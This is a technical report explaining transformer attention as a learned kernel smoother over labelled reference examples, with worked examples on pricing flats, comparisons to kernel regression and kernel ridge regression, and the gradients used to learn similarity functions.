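# Attention as a learned similarity kernel for retrieving labels from a reference set

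## Background: attention, kernel regression and reference sets

Attention is the central operation of the transformer, the neural network design that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe as the standard architecture for building large language models. An attention layer measures how similar an item is to each of a set of other items, and returns an average of what those items hold, weighted by similarity. Statisticians have used this kind of weighted average to predict labels since 1964, in a method called kernel regression. Attention adds a measure of similarity that the network learns from data.

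An estate agent has to price a flat of 62 square metres and has three recent sales to go by: 50 square metres for €200,000, 60 for €230,000 and 90 for €380,000. These sales form a *reference set*, the labelled examples that a person or a model can use when making a prediction. Here, the label is the price. A reference set could also be a hospital table that pairs patients' records with their survival times, or a few film reviews in a language model's prompt, each followed by the word "positive" or "negative".

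### Queries, keys and values

A program can compare two flats only if each is represented as a list of numbers. Flats already have suitable numbers, such as floor area, storey and year of construction, but words do not, so a neural network assigns each word a vector, called an *embedding*, and adjusts it during training. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used embeddings of 512 numbers.

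Labels also have to enter the network as vectors. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, padded each numerical label with zeros to the length of an input, then passed inputs and labels through the same learned linear map, so each example took up two positions in the sequence. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, stacked each input and its label into a single vector, with a zero in place of the unknown label.

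An attention layer multiplies these embeddings by three matrices, which training has set, and so produces three kinds of vector:

- The *query* represents the item that needs a label. (Researchers also use the word for the item itself.)
- A *key* represents a stored item for the purpose of matching. The layer compares it with the query.
- A *value* is the content that a stored item contributes when its key matches. In a labelling task, this is the label or some encoding of it.

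In the estate agent's problem, the query comes from the 62-square-metre flat, the keys from the three sold flats, and the values from their prices.

The comparison of a query $q$ with a key $k_i$ gives a *score*, a single number that is higher for a better match. In the transformer, the score is the dot product of the two vectors divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is their length. Scores can be negative and can add up to anything, so the layer passes them through the *softmax* function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials:

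$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}, \qquad s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

The resulting weights $\alpha_i$ are positive and add up to one. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Stacking the queries, keys and values into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ gives the formula for *scaled dot-product attention* as Vaswani and colleagues wrote it:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

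The attention weights depend on the size of the scores as well as their order. *Queries, Keys, and Values*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an example with three keys whose scores are 0, −1 and −2, where the first key is identical to the query. Softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so even a perfect match gets only two thirds of the weight. Multiplying all three scores by ten raises the first key's weight to 99.995%. The *sharpness* of a lookup is how quickly weight falls as similarity falls. Practitioners often set it by dividing the scores by a number called the "temperature" before the softmax. Temperatures below one sharpen the lookup, and temperatures above one flatten it.

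This is also why the transformer divides dot products by $\sqrt{d_k}$. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean zero and variance one, their dot product has variance $d_k$. When $d_k = 64$, typical scores would be around 8 in size, large enough for the softmax to put nearly all the weight on one key. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that gradients become extremely small in that regime, which would slow learning. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ brings the variance back to one.

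A transformer layer runs several of these lookups in parallel, each in an *attention head* with its own query, key and value matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads with vectors of length 64, then joined the eight outputs and multiplied the result by one more matrix. With several heads, a network could match flats by floor area in one head and by distance from the station in another, instead of combining everything into a single average.

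### Nearest neighbours and the Nadaraya–Watson estimator

The estate agent's problem can be solved without a neural network. *Nearest-neighbour* prediction finds the most similar items in the reference set and averages their labels. With one neighbour, the 62-square-metre flat gets the price of the 60-square-metre one, €230,000. With two, it gets €215,000, and with all three, €270,000. A drawback is that predictions can jump abruptly. With one neighbour, the predicted price rises by €150,000 as a flat's size passes 75 square metres, because its nearest neighbour changes from the 60-square-metre flat to the 90-square-metre one.

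Nadaraya (1964), in *On Estimating Regression*, and Watson (1964), in *Smooth Regression Analysis*, independently proposed a smoother rule. Every labelled example contributes to the prediction, in proportion to its similarity to the query. For a query $x$ and a reference set of $n$ items $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the *Nadaraya–Watson estimator* is

$$\hat{y}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(x, x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} K(x, x_j)}.$$

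The function $K$ is the *kernel*, a non-negative measure of how similar two items are, and prediction by this formula is *kernel regression*. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $K(x, x_i) = \exp(-\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, where the *bandwidth* $\sigma$ sets how far away an example can be and still count. Applied to the three sales, the formula gives very different answers at different bandwidths:

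| Bandwidth | Weight on 50 m² | Weight on 60 m² | Weight on 90 m² | Predicted price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m² | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | €230,000 |
| 10 m² | 32.7% | 65.9% | 1.3% | €222,200 |
| 100 m² | 33.6% | 33.8% | 32.5% | €268,700 |

A very small bandwidth, which corresponds to high sharpness, reproduces the nearest neighbour's label, and a very large one approaches the plain average of all the labels. A bandwidth between these extremes usually works better. *Queries, Keys, and Values* illustrates this with 40 noisy points scattered around a known curve. A bandwidth of 0.1 fits the noise in individual labels and a bandwidth of 2.0 flattens the curve, while 0.5 follows it closely except near the ends, where all the neighbours lie on one side. Under suitable conditions, if the reference set grows and the bandwidth shrinks at the right rate, the prediction converges to the true average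 label for items like the query.

Softmax attention has the same form, with the exponential of the score as its kernel, so *Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) describes attention as a kernel smoother over its inputs. "Kernel" has a looser meaning here than in much of statistics, because the similarity need not be symmetric. A Gaussian kernel gives two items the same similarity whichever is the query, because it depends only on the Euclidean distance between them. Attention uses different matrices for queries and keys, so the score of A against B can differ from the score of B against A. *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021) proves that dot-product attention can learn any asymmetric kernel of a very general class.

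More importantly, in classical kernel regression a statistician picks the kernel and perhaps tunes its bandwidth, whereas attention generalises the method by allowing the weighting function to be learned (*An Attentive Survey of Attention Models*, 2019). Suppose the list of sales also recorded the colour of each front door. A Euclidean kernel over all the columns would count door colour towards similarity along with floor area. In *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction*, Craig, Chatterjee and Tibshirani (2025) argue for a "supervised" similarity, under which two items are alike only if they share features that help to predict the label.

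### What the weights hold and what the reference set holds

A trained transformer uses information from its weights and from the reference set. The weights are the numbers in its matrices, which training adjusts and which then stay fixed. The reference set is part of the input, along with the query. If we replace the three flats with three from another city, the prediction changes even though the weights stay the same.

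Older methods tend to rely on either fitted parameters or stored data. Linear regression compresses the labelled data into a few coefficients and can then make predictions without the data. Kernel regression with a fixed kernel keeps the data and little else. A transformer that labels items by attention uses both. Its learned weights determine which reference items count as similar and how sharply attention favours them, and the reference set supplies the labels.

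*In-context learning* is when a model performs a task using examples in its input, with no change to its weights. Garg and colleagues give the example of a language model that receives the French words for "house" and "cat" with their translations, then "chien", and completes the sequence with "dog". Some researchers apply the term to any behaviour that improves as a prompt gets longer, but the narrower sense, with labelled examples of a task, is the relevant one for retrieval from a reference set.

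Zhang and colleagues point out that, from the outside, in-context learning looks like any other learning algorithm, in that it takes labelled data and returns predictions for new items. Ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a straight line, would qualify as an in-context learner of linear functions. The transformer differs because optimisation over many example tasks produced its algorithm. "Training data" can therefore mean either the example tasks used to set the weights or the labelled data supplied with a new task. A *tabular foundation model*, a transformer pretrained on many tables, takes a labelled table from its user. Most people would call that table the training set, although the model's weights never change in response to it. In this report, that table is the reference set, and "training" refers only to the earlier process that set the weights.

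An experiment by Garg and colleagues illustrates the division. They trained a transformer from scratch on random linear functions of 20 variables. Each prompt contained input–output pairs from a new function, followed by a query. With 40 examples in the prompt, the model's error was below 0.001, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. The weights could not have contained the answer in advance, because even the best match among the 32 million functions used in training would have left an expected error of about 0.2. The model must therefore have worked out the answer from the examples.

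### Two meanings of out-of-distribution

With two stores of information, there are two ways for a query to be unfamiliar, and the literature uses *out-of-distribution* for both.

In one sense, the query differs from the reference set, as when the estate agent has sales of flats between 50 and 90 square metres and must price a villa of 400. Garg and colleagues tested a version of this by choosing a sign for each of the 20 coordinates and giving every example in the prompt those same signs. The query's signs were random, so it almost always lay outside the corner of the space that contained the examples. With 40 examples the model's error was 0.004, compared with 0.0006 on ordinary prompts.

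In the other sense, the whole task, reference set and query together, differs from the tasks on which the model trained, though the query may still resemble its reference set. When Garg and colleagues tripled the size of all the inputs in a prompt, including the query, the same model's error with 40 examples rose to 0.58. The query was no further from the examples, relative to their spread, than in an ordinary prompt, but the prompt as a whole was unlike those in training. The second kind of change hurt performance far more than the first in these two tests of this model, though a different pair of tests could reverse that result. A single figure for "out-of-distribution performance" would hide the difference between the two.

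A new task need not be out-of-distribution in this second sense. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) calls a test task in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution of tasks as those in training, even if the model has never seen that particular task, and out-of-distribution if it comes from another. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on linear functions whose weight vectors lay within a chosen angle of one fixed direction, and varied that angle. They then tested the models on functions whose vectors pointed elsewhere. Models trained on a narrow range of directions did well only inside that range. In a setting without noise, once the angle passed about 120 degrees, the models did about equally well in every direction, including those left out of training.

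### Kinds of shift

Statisticians also sort changes in data by which part of the distribution moves. Write $X$ for the inputs and $Y$ for the labels. Their joint distribution factorises as $P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$, and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) defines three shifts from these factors:

- *Covariate shift*: $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. The flats on offer are larger than before, but a flat of a given size still fetches the same price.
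- *Label shift*: $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same. A disease becomes more common, and its symptoms are what they always were.
- *Concept shift*, or concept drift: $P(Y \mid X)$ changes and $P(X)$ stays the same. The market rises, and an identical flat now costs more.

Each definition compares two distributions, and for a model with a reference set we need to specify which two. For example, concept shift could be a rise in prices. If prices rose after the model was trained but before the list of sales was drawn up, the list already contains the new prices, and a model that takes its labels from it can follow the market without retraining. But if prices rose after the list was drawn up, every label in it is too low, however good the similarity function is.

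Authors also use the term "covariate shift" for different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues reserve it for a change between the inputs in the training prompts and those in the test prompts, and call a mismatch between a query and the examples in its own prompt a *query shift*. They analysed a transformer with a single attention layer and no softmax, trained on linear functions. Given enough examples in the prompt, the model tolerated very general query shifts. It failed under covariate shift, even after training on prompts with a variety of input distributions. In their experiments, larger transformers with softmax attention performed better under this shift.

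## How softmax attention computes a weighted average of labels

Softmax attention and kernel regression both predict by taking a weighted average of known labels, so they can differ only in the weights. Each softmax weight is proportional to a Gaussian kernel weight multiplied by a factor that depends on the key's length. When all the keys have the same length, that factor cancels and attention is exactly Gaussian kernel regression.

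In this example, the reference set has three items, with inputs 0, 1 and 2 and labels 0, 1 and 4. Each label is the square of its input, but the predictor has only the three pairs. The query is 1.4, so the true answer is 1.96. To keep the arithmetic short, the query and key matrices leave the inputs unchanged, so the keys are also 0, 1 and 2. The keys are one-dimensional, so dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ changes nothing.

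### From a dot product to a distance

The squared distance between a query and a key expands to $|q-k|^2 = |q|^2 + |k|^2 - 2\,q \cdot k$. Rearranging gives

$$q \cdot k = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|q|^2 + |k|^2 - |q-k|^2\right),$$

and exponentiating both sides splits the softmax numerator into three factors:

$$\exp(q \cdot k_i) = \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}|q|^2\right)\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}|k_i|^2\right)\,\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}|q-k_i|^2\right).$$

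The last factor is a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of one. The query factor, $\exp(|q|^2/2)$, is the same for every reference item, so it cancels between the numerator and denominator of the softmax. The key factor, $\exp(|k_i|^2/2)$, differs from item to item and stays. Ilin, Sushko and Krishna (2026) prove this for arbitrary vectors in *DiScoFormer* and point out that the key factor is the only difference between a softmax attention head and exact Gaussian smoothing.

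In the example, the key factor changes the answer a good deal:

| Key | Label | Gaussian kernel | Key factor | Weight, Gaussian kernel | Weight, dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.923 | 1.65 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.835 | 7.39 | 0.39 | 0.76 |

The Gaussian kernel predicts about 2.00, close to the true 1.96. The dot product predicts about 3.25 because it puts three quarters of the weight on key 2, although key 1 is nearer to the query. In one dimension, the score $qk$ is linear in $k$, so a key at one end of the range always has the highest score. Key 1 cannot get the largest weight for any query, even a query of exactly 1.

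One remedy is to give all the keys the same length, so that the key factor is constant and cancels along with the query factor. This does not work in one dimension, where scaling keys 1 and 2 to unit length turns both into 1. Two dimensions are enough, because the inputs can sit at different angles on a circle.

Another remedy keeps the lengths unchanged and adds each item's squared length as a feature. Ilin and colleagues prove that attention then reproduces a Gaussian smoother exactly. In the example, the key becomes the pair $(k, k^2)$ and the query becomes $(q, -\tfrac{1}{2})$. Their dot product is $qk - k^2/2$, and the subtracted term removes the key factor. The three scores become 0, 0.9 and 0.8, and the softmax returns the Gaussian weights of 0.18, 0.43 and 0.39.

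The key factor may still be useful. It acts like a prior weight on each reference item, fixed before any query arrives, and a trained network could use it to favour some items over others. Zuo, Yin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Local Linear Attention* that it can carry information about position, so they see no need to normalise keys to read attention as kernel regression.

The length of the query also affects the weights, even though the query factor cancels. Doubling a query doubles all of its scores and the gaps between them. If the keys have equal length, a long query therefore produces a sharper lookup than a short one pointing in the same direction.

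### Why the answer is an average

*FourierFormer* (Nguyen, Pham et al., 2022) derives the same formula from statistics. It treats each key as an input and its value as a noisy observation of an unknown function at that input. It estimates the joint distribution of keys and values by placing a small Gaussian on each observed pair, then takes the mean value given the query, which is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. With normalised keys and a squared bandwidth of $\sqrt{d_k}$, this estimator is scaled dot-product attention.

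Zuo and colleagues describe the same average as a fitting problem. Suppose that a predictor must choose a single number $c$ to stand for all the labels near the query, and pays a penalty of

$$\sum_i w_i\,(y_i - c)^2,$$

where $w_i$ is the similarity of item $i$ to the query. Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives $c = \sum_i w_i y_i / \sum_i w_i$, the kernel regression prediction. In other words, attention fits a horizontal line through the neighbourhood of each query, and it fits a new one for every query. Zuo and colleagues replace the horizontal line with a sloping one. Craig and colleagues, whose work on supervised similarity came up earlier, use attention weights to fit a further model instead of averaging the labels directly.

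A horizontal fit can be wrong even at a stored key. For a query of 1, the Gaussian kernel predicts 1.55, although the reference set contains that input with its correct label, 1. Keys 0 and 2 are equally far from the query and get equal weight, but the label of key 2 (4) is farther from 1 than the label of key 0 (0), so the average is above 1.

The derivation also applies to categorical labels. If each value is a vector with a one in the position of its class and zeros elsewhere, the weighted average gives each class's share of the total weight. If the labels of the three items were "red", "blue" and "blue", the Gaussian weights would give 18% red and 82% blue.

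### Sharpness and the nearest neighbour

Multiplying the squared distance by a number $\beta$ gives the kernel $\exp(-\beta\,|q-k|^2/2)$, in which a larger $\beta$ means a sharper lookup. The bandwidth is $1/\sqrt{\beta}$. The corresponding change to attention is to multiply all the scores by $\beta$, which also changes the key factor to $\exp(\beta |k|^2/2)$. For the query 1.4 the results are as follows, with the weights being those of the Gaussian kernel:

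| $\beta$ | Weight on key 0 | Weight on key 1 | Weight on key 2 | Gaussian prediction | Dot-product prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 2.00 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 2.17 | 3.99 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.23 | 4.00 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

As $\beta$ grows, the Gaussian prediction approaches 1, the label of the nearest key, because the weight of every item further away goes to zero. An item's weight relative to the nearest one is $\exp(-\beta\,(d_i^2 - d_{\min}^2)/2)$, where $d_i$ is its distance from the query and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance, so the weight shrinks more slowly when the gap between the squared distances is small. The gap between keys 1 and 2 is only 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.2, so key 2 still has 8% of the weight at $\beta = 25$. The dot-product prediction instead approaches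 the label of the longest key, 4.

The prediction at $\beta = 1$ is good partly by luck, because two errors offset each other. The weighted average of the keys is only 1.22, below 1.4, which lowers the prediction. But the keys are spread out, so the average of their squares is larger than the square of their average, which raises it. At $\beta = 4$ the two errors don't cancel, and the prediction is too high.

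*Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for queries and keys of unit length, the kernel's bandwidth is the square root of the softmax temperature. The transformer's division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ therefore amounts to a bandwidth of $d_k^{1/4}$, which would be about 2.8 for the original transformer's heads, where $d_k = 64$. Two vectors of unit length are never more than 2 apart, so with this scaling the best possible match would get at most 1.28 times the weight of the worst. A head with normalised vectors could then hardly distinguish between keys, so it needs its own scale. The attention in *Cubit* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has a learnable multiplier for each head, so one head can average broadly while another comes close to a nearest-neighbour lookup.

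Santos and colleagues also show which kernels correspond to normalisations that, unlike the softmax, can give items zero weight. Keeping only the $k$ highest scores before the softmax gives Gaussian kernel regression on the $k$ nearest neighbours. Sparsemax, which subtracts a threshold from the scores and sets negative results to zero, corresponds to the Epanechnikov kernel, $\max(0,\, 1 - d^2/h^2)$, with a bandwidth $h$ that adjusts to each query. With $h$ fixed at 1, this kernel gives key 0 in the example zero weight, because it is 1.4 away, and predicts 2.30 from the other two.

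### Other kernels and the cost of symmetry

If we view attention as a kernel smoother, the exponential of a dot product is only one of many possible kernels. Tsai and colleagues define an attention layer as a combination of a non-negative kernel $k(x_q, x_k)$, a function that gives each item a value, and a filter that determines which items a query can use. The filter hides later words in a language model and restricts the average to the reference set in a labelling task.

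Tsai and colleagues then tried different kernels in a transformer, keeping the rest of the model the same. They scored the models on German–English translation with BLEU, where higher is better, and on text prediction with perplexity, where lower is better. For each kernel, they trained one version with separate query and key matrices and a symmetric version that used one matrix for both.

| Kernel | BLEU, separate matrices | BLEU, one matrix | Perplexity, separate matrices | Perplexity, one matrix |
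|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared dot product | 32.72 | 32.43 | 25.91 | 26.25 |
| Exponential of the dot product | 33.98 | 33.78 | 24.10 | 24.01 |
| Gaussian | 34.26 | 34.14 | 24.13 | 24.21 |

A dot product without the exponential failed to train on either task. Tsai and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it can be negative, while a smoother's weights must be positive. The Gaussian kernel did about as well as the exponential one, so the key-dependent factor made little difference on these tasks. Sharing one matrix also reduced performance very little.

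A fully symmetric design multiplies one symmetric kernel for the content of words by another for their positions. It reached a BLEU of 34.71, above the original transformer's 33.98. Its perplexity of 24.28 was slightly worse than the 24.10 of the best asymmetric design tested, but it used a third fewer attention parameters than that design.

Later work is more cautious about symmetry. In *Your Query Is My Key*, SS (2026) argues that a language model's lookups have a direction, which a shared matrix cannot express. A shared matrix also prevents any item from having a negative score with itself. SS cites a systematic comparison by Kayyam and colleagues, which found that sharing the query and key matrices damaged this directionality, while sharing the key and value matrices preserved quality. *Symmetric Dot-Product Attention for Efficient Training of BERT Language Models* (2024) uses one shared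 matrix followed by small separate ones, so that training determines how much queries and keys have in common.

The results of Tsai and colleagues do not really contradict this. In their text-prediction runs, direction could still enter through the filter, which hid later words, or through the asymmetric part of the kernel that handles position, which they did not change.

Trained models differ in how symmetric the product of their query and key matrices becomes when nothing enforces symmetry. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) scored this product in dozens of public models, on a scale where 1 means fully symmetric and a random matrix scores close to 0. BERT-base, which was trained to fill in missing words from the context on both sides, had a median score of 0.51 across its layers. LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B, which were trained to predict the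 next word, both scored 0.00. The paper attributes the difference to the training objective. When a model fills in missing words, any two words can serve as context for each other, but when it predicts the next word, only earlier words serve as context for later ones.

It is less obvious which pattern is better for labelled examples. A flat in the reference set has a known price and the query flat does not, so the two play different roles in the calculation, although their similarity seems mutual. Even a symmetric kernel produces asymmetric weights, because the kernel values for each query are divided by their own sum. For example, with the Gaussian kernel at $\beta = 1$, key 1 gets a weight of 0.35 when the query is 0, but key 0 gets 0.27 when the query is 1.

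### What "kernel" does not imply

Classical kernel methods use a stricter kind of kernel, called a *Mercer kernel*. According to *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines*, a Mercer kernel must be symmetric and *positive semi-definite*. The second condition means that for any set of items with similarity matrix $K$ and any list of numbers $c$, the sum $c^\top K c$ is never negative. These conditions make the optimisation problems behind methods such as support vector machines convex, so a solver can reliably find the best solution.

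A Mercer kernel must be symmetric and positive semidefinite, but averaging labels requires neither property. For example, if two items each have a similarity of 1 to themselves and 3 to each other, then with $c = (1, -1)$ the sum $\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j)$ is 1 − 3 − 3 + 1 = −4, so this similarity is not a Mercer kernel. Kernel regression still works with it. When one of the items is the query, its own label gets a weight of one quarter and the other item's label gets three quarters. The similarities only need to be non-negative, with at least one above zero.

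More importantly for deep networks, the similarity of two items in attention can depend on other items, unlike in classical kernel regression. With a classical kernel, adding a fourth example to the set of three would shrink all the existing weights by the same factor, so at $\beta = 1$ key 2 would still have 0.905 times the weight of key 1. From the second layer of a transformer onward, queries and keys come from vectors that earlier layers have already mixed with information from other items, so a new example can change how similar two old ones are.

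In a transformer's later layers, a value vector may hold a label mixed with input features and other items' labels, and feed-forward layers transform the attention output again before the model produces an answer. A single attention step is therefore exactly equivalent to kernel regression when its values are the labels, but a transformer can contain such steps without being a kernel regression from end to end.

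### From opaque to distance-based prediction

Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, use these distinctions to define a scale of how far a user can trace a prediction back to individual examples. They write the weight of a reference item $x_i$ for a query $x$ as $K_D(q_D(x), k_D(x_i))$, where $q_D$ and $k_D$ map the query and the reference item to vectors and $K_D$ compares the vectors. The subscript $D$ means that all three functions may depend on the entire reference set.

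| Level | Form of the prediction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, opaque | Any function of the query and the reference set | A transformer that ends in a feed-forward network |
| 1, mechanistic | Weighted average of labels, with separate maps for query and reference items | Softmax attention over labels with separate query and key matrices |
| 2, geometric | Weighted average of labels, with one map for both | The exponential dot product on shared vectors |
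| 3, distance-based | As level 2, with a weight that depends only on Euclidean distance | Gaussian kernel regression, nearest neighbours |

At level 1, a user can see that, say, 40% of a prediction came from one patient record, but cannot picture why, because the query and the record are in different spaces. At level 2 they share a space, but an item scored as similar to the query may not be near it. The dot-product predictor in the running example is at level 2, and it gave most of its weight to the key that was further away. The nearest item is certain to get the most weight only at level 3.

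A second scale ranks predictors by how much of them adapts to each dataset. At the bottom, the vectors and the kernel are fixed in advance, as in textbook kernel regression. One level up, a user tunes the bandwidth for each dataset. At the next level, the vectors also depend on the dataset, through either fresh training or in-context learning. At the top, the form of the kernel changes too. The two scales are independent, so a method can be fully distance-based in its last step even if a large network shapes the space in which it measures distance. Miftachov and colleagues build such a model, KernelICL, by replacing the final layer of a tabular foundation model with an explicit kernel.

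That combination lets the user check which examples mattered and how much, but explaining why the network placed them close together is as hard as before.

### Kernel ridge regression

Kernel regression is easy to confuse with *kernel ridge regression*, which also predicts from similarities to stored examples. Zheng and colleagues set the two side by side. Kernel ridge regression looks for a smooth function that fits all the labels at once, with a penalty $\lambda$ that controls how much smoothness counts against fit. Its prediction for an input $x$ is

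$$\hat{y}(x) = \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} Y,$$

where $\mathbf{k}(x)$ lists the similarities between $x$ and the reference items, $K$ holds the similarities of the reference items to one another, $I$ is the identity matrix and $Y$ holds the labels. The matrix inverse stands for a system of linear equations, with one equation for every example. Softmax attention solves no such system. It never compares the reference items with each other in the course of the lookup, and the only thing that connects their weights is the shared sum in the denominator.

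In the running example, with $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, kernel ridge regression predicts 2.30 for the query 1.4. This is further from 1.96 than kernel regression's prediction of 2.00, which was close by luck. But kernel ridge regression returns the exact label at every stored key, whereas kernel regression gave 1.55 for an input whose label is 1. Kernel ridge regression effectively weights the three labels by −0.15, 0.79 and 0.38. Negative weights, which are impossible in softmax attention, allow it to predict values outside the range of the labels.

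The two methods also treat repeated items differently. Suppose the item with input 2 and label 4 appears twice in the reference set. Kernel regression counts it twice, and its prediction for an input of 1.4 rises from 2.00 to 2.56. Kernel ridge regression still predicts 2.30 as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, because its linear system accounts for the duplication.

Solving the system safely requires a symmetric, positive semi-definite $K$, a condition attention doesn't need. Zheng and colleagues faced this constraint when they built Cubit, a transformer variant that replaces softmax attention with kernel ridge regression. They computed the similarities among stored items from a single set of vectors so that the inverse exists, but kept separate query and key matrices for the lookup because using one set throughout was too restrictive. On a corpus of books, the hybrid reached a slightly lower loss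 than a standard transformer of the same size, 125 million parameters (3.417 against 3.451).

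## How the similarity function is learned from labelled examples

In the worked examples so far, the query and key matrices left their inputs unchanged. Training adjusts these matrices, and any network that feeds them, to reduce prediction error. The similarity function affects the error through the scores, so the first step is to find how the error changes when a single score changes.

### The gradient of the prediction error

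In classification, as described earlier, the predicted probability of a label $y$ is its share of the total weight:

$$p(y) = \sum_{i:\,y_i = y} \alpha_i.$$

Training usually minimises $-\log p(y)$, where $y$ is the query's true label. This loss is zero when all the weight is on items with the right label, and it grows without limit as their share of the weight approaches zero.

Raising the score $s_i$ raises the weight $\alpha_i$ and lowers every other weight, because the weights add up to one. The exact rule is $\partial \alpha_j / \partial s_i = \alpha_j(\mathbb{1}[i=j] - \alpha_i)$. Adding this up over the items with the right label gives $\partial p(y)/\partial s_i = \alpha_i - \alpha_i\,p(y)$ if item $i$ is one of them and $-\alpha_i\,p(y)$ if it is not. Dividing by $-p(y)$ gives the gradient of the loss:

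$$\frac{\partial\,(-\log p(y))}{\partial s_i} = \begin{cases} \alpha_i - \dfrac{\alpha_i}{p(y)} & \text{if item } i \text{ has the right label,}\\[2mm] \alpha_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Training moves each score in the direction opposite to its gradient. Scores of items with the wrong label therefore fall, and scores of items with the right label rise, since $p(y)$ is below one. For the query 1.4 and the keys 0, 1 and 2, labelled red, blue and blue, the Gaussian weights give these gradients:

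| Key | Label | Weight | Gradient if the query is blue | Gradient if the query is red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Red | 0.18 | +0.18 | −0.82 |
| 1 | Blue | 0.43 | −0.09 | +0.43 |
| 2 | Blue | 0.39 | −0.08 | +0.39 |

Each column adds up to zero, apart from rounding. The total upward push on the scores of items with the correct label is $1 - p(y)$, so the scores change a lot after a bad prediction and very little after a good one.

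Items with the correct label share that push in proportion to the weight they already have. If the reference set also held a red item with key 5, its weight would be about 0.0007, and for a red query it would get 1/245 of the push on key 0. Training thus strengthens existing matches and leaves distant items of the same class roughly where they are. This is useful when a class has separate clusters, such as sevens written with and without a crossbar. A method that pulls all items of a class together would tend to merge these clusters.

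An item's small weight matters only relative to the weights of other items with the right label. In the last column of the table, key 0 has the smallest weight but the largest gradient, because it is the only red item and gets the whole push.

Maximising $\log p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability given to the correct label, divides each query's gradient by $p(y)$, which gives more weight to queries the similarity function handles badly. *Neighbourhood Components Analysis* (Goldberger, Roweis and colleagues, 2004), an early method for learning a similarity function from labelled examples, maximised $p(y)$ itself, summed over all queries. Each query's gradients with respect to the similarity scores are then smaller than $p(y)$ in size, so a query with $p(y) = 0.001$ has almost no effect on training, even though it is handled very badly. Goldberger and colleagues also tried maximising the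 logarithm and found very similar results. *Revisiting Nearest Neighbor for Tabular Data* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found the logarithm slightly better on 27 classification datasets.

### From scores to a similarity function

Scores are not free parameters, so the push on each one has to pass into the weights of the model. In Neighbourhood Components Analysis, the only parameters are the entries of a matrix $A$, and the score is the negative squared distance between the query and an item after $A$ has transformed both. If $d_i$ is the difference between the query and item $i$ before the transformation, the gradient of $\log p(y)$ for one query is

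$$\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial A} = 2A\left(\sum_{i} \alpha_i\, d_i d_i^\top \;-\; \sum_{i:\,y_i=y} \frac{\alpha_i}{p(y)}\, d_i d_i^\top\right).$$

The first sum measures how much the query differs from its neighbours in general, and the second measures how much it differs from neighbours with the right label. $A$ stretches a direction if right-label neighbours are closer to the query along it than other neighbours are, and shrinks it if they are farther away. In the flat example, with labels such as "cheap" and "expensive", $A$ would stretch the floor-area direction. Door colour would vary about as much among right-label neighbours as among all neighbours, so the two sums would nearly cancel along that direction, and door colour would lose influence relative to floor area.

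Goldberger and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data in which five classes formed concentric rings in two dimensions and a third dimension held only noise. Their method recovered the rings. Principal component analysis, which picks the directions of greatest variance without using labels, included the noise in its two-dimensional summary when the noise was large.

Doubling every entry of $A$ multiplies all squared distances by four, which concentrates the attention weights on the nearest examples. Training can therefore set the effective number of neighbours as well as which directions matter.

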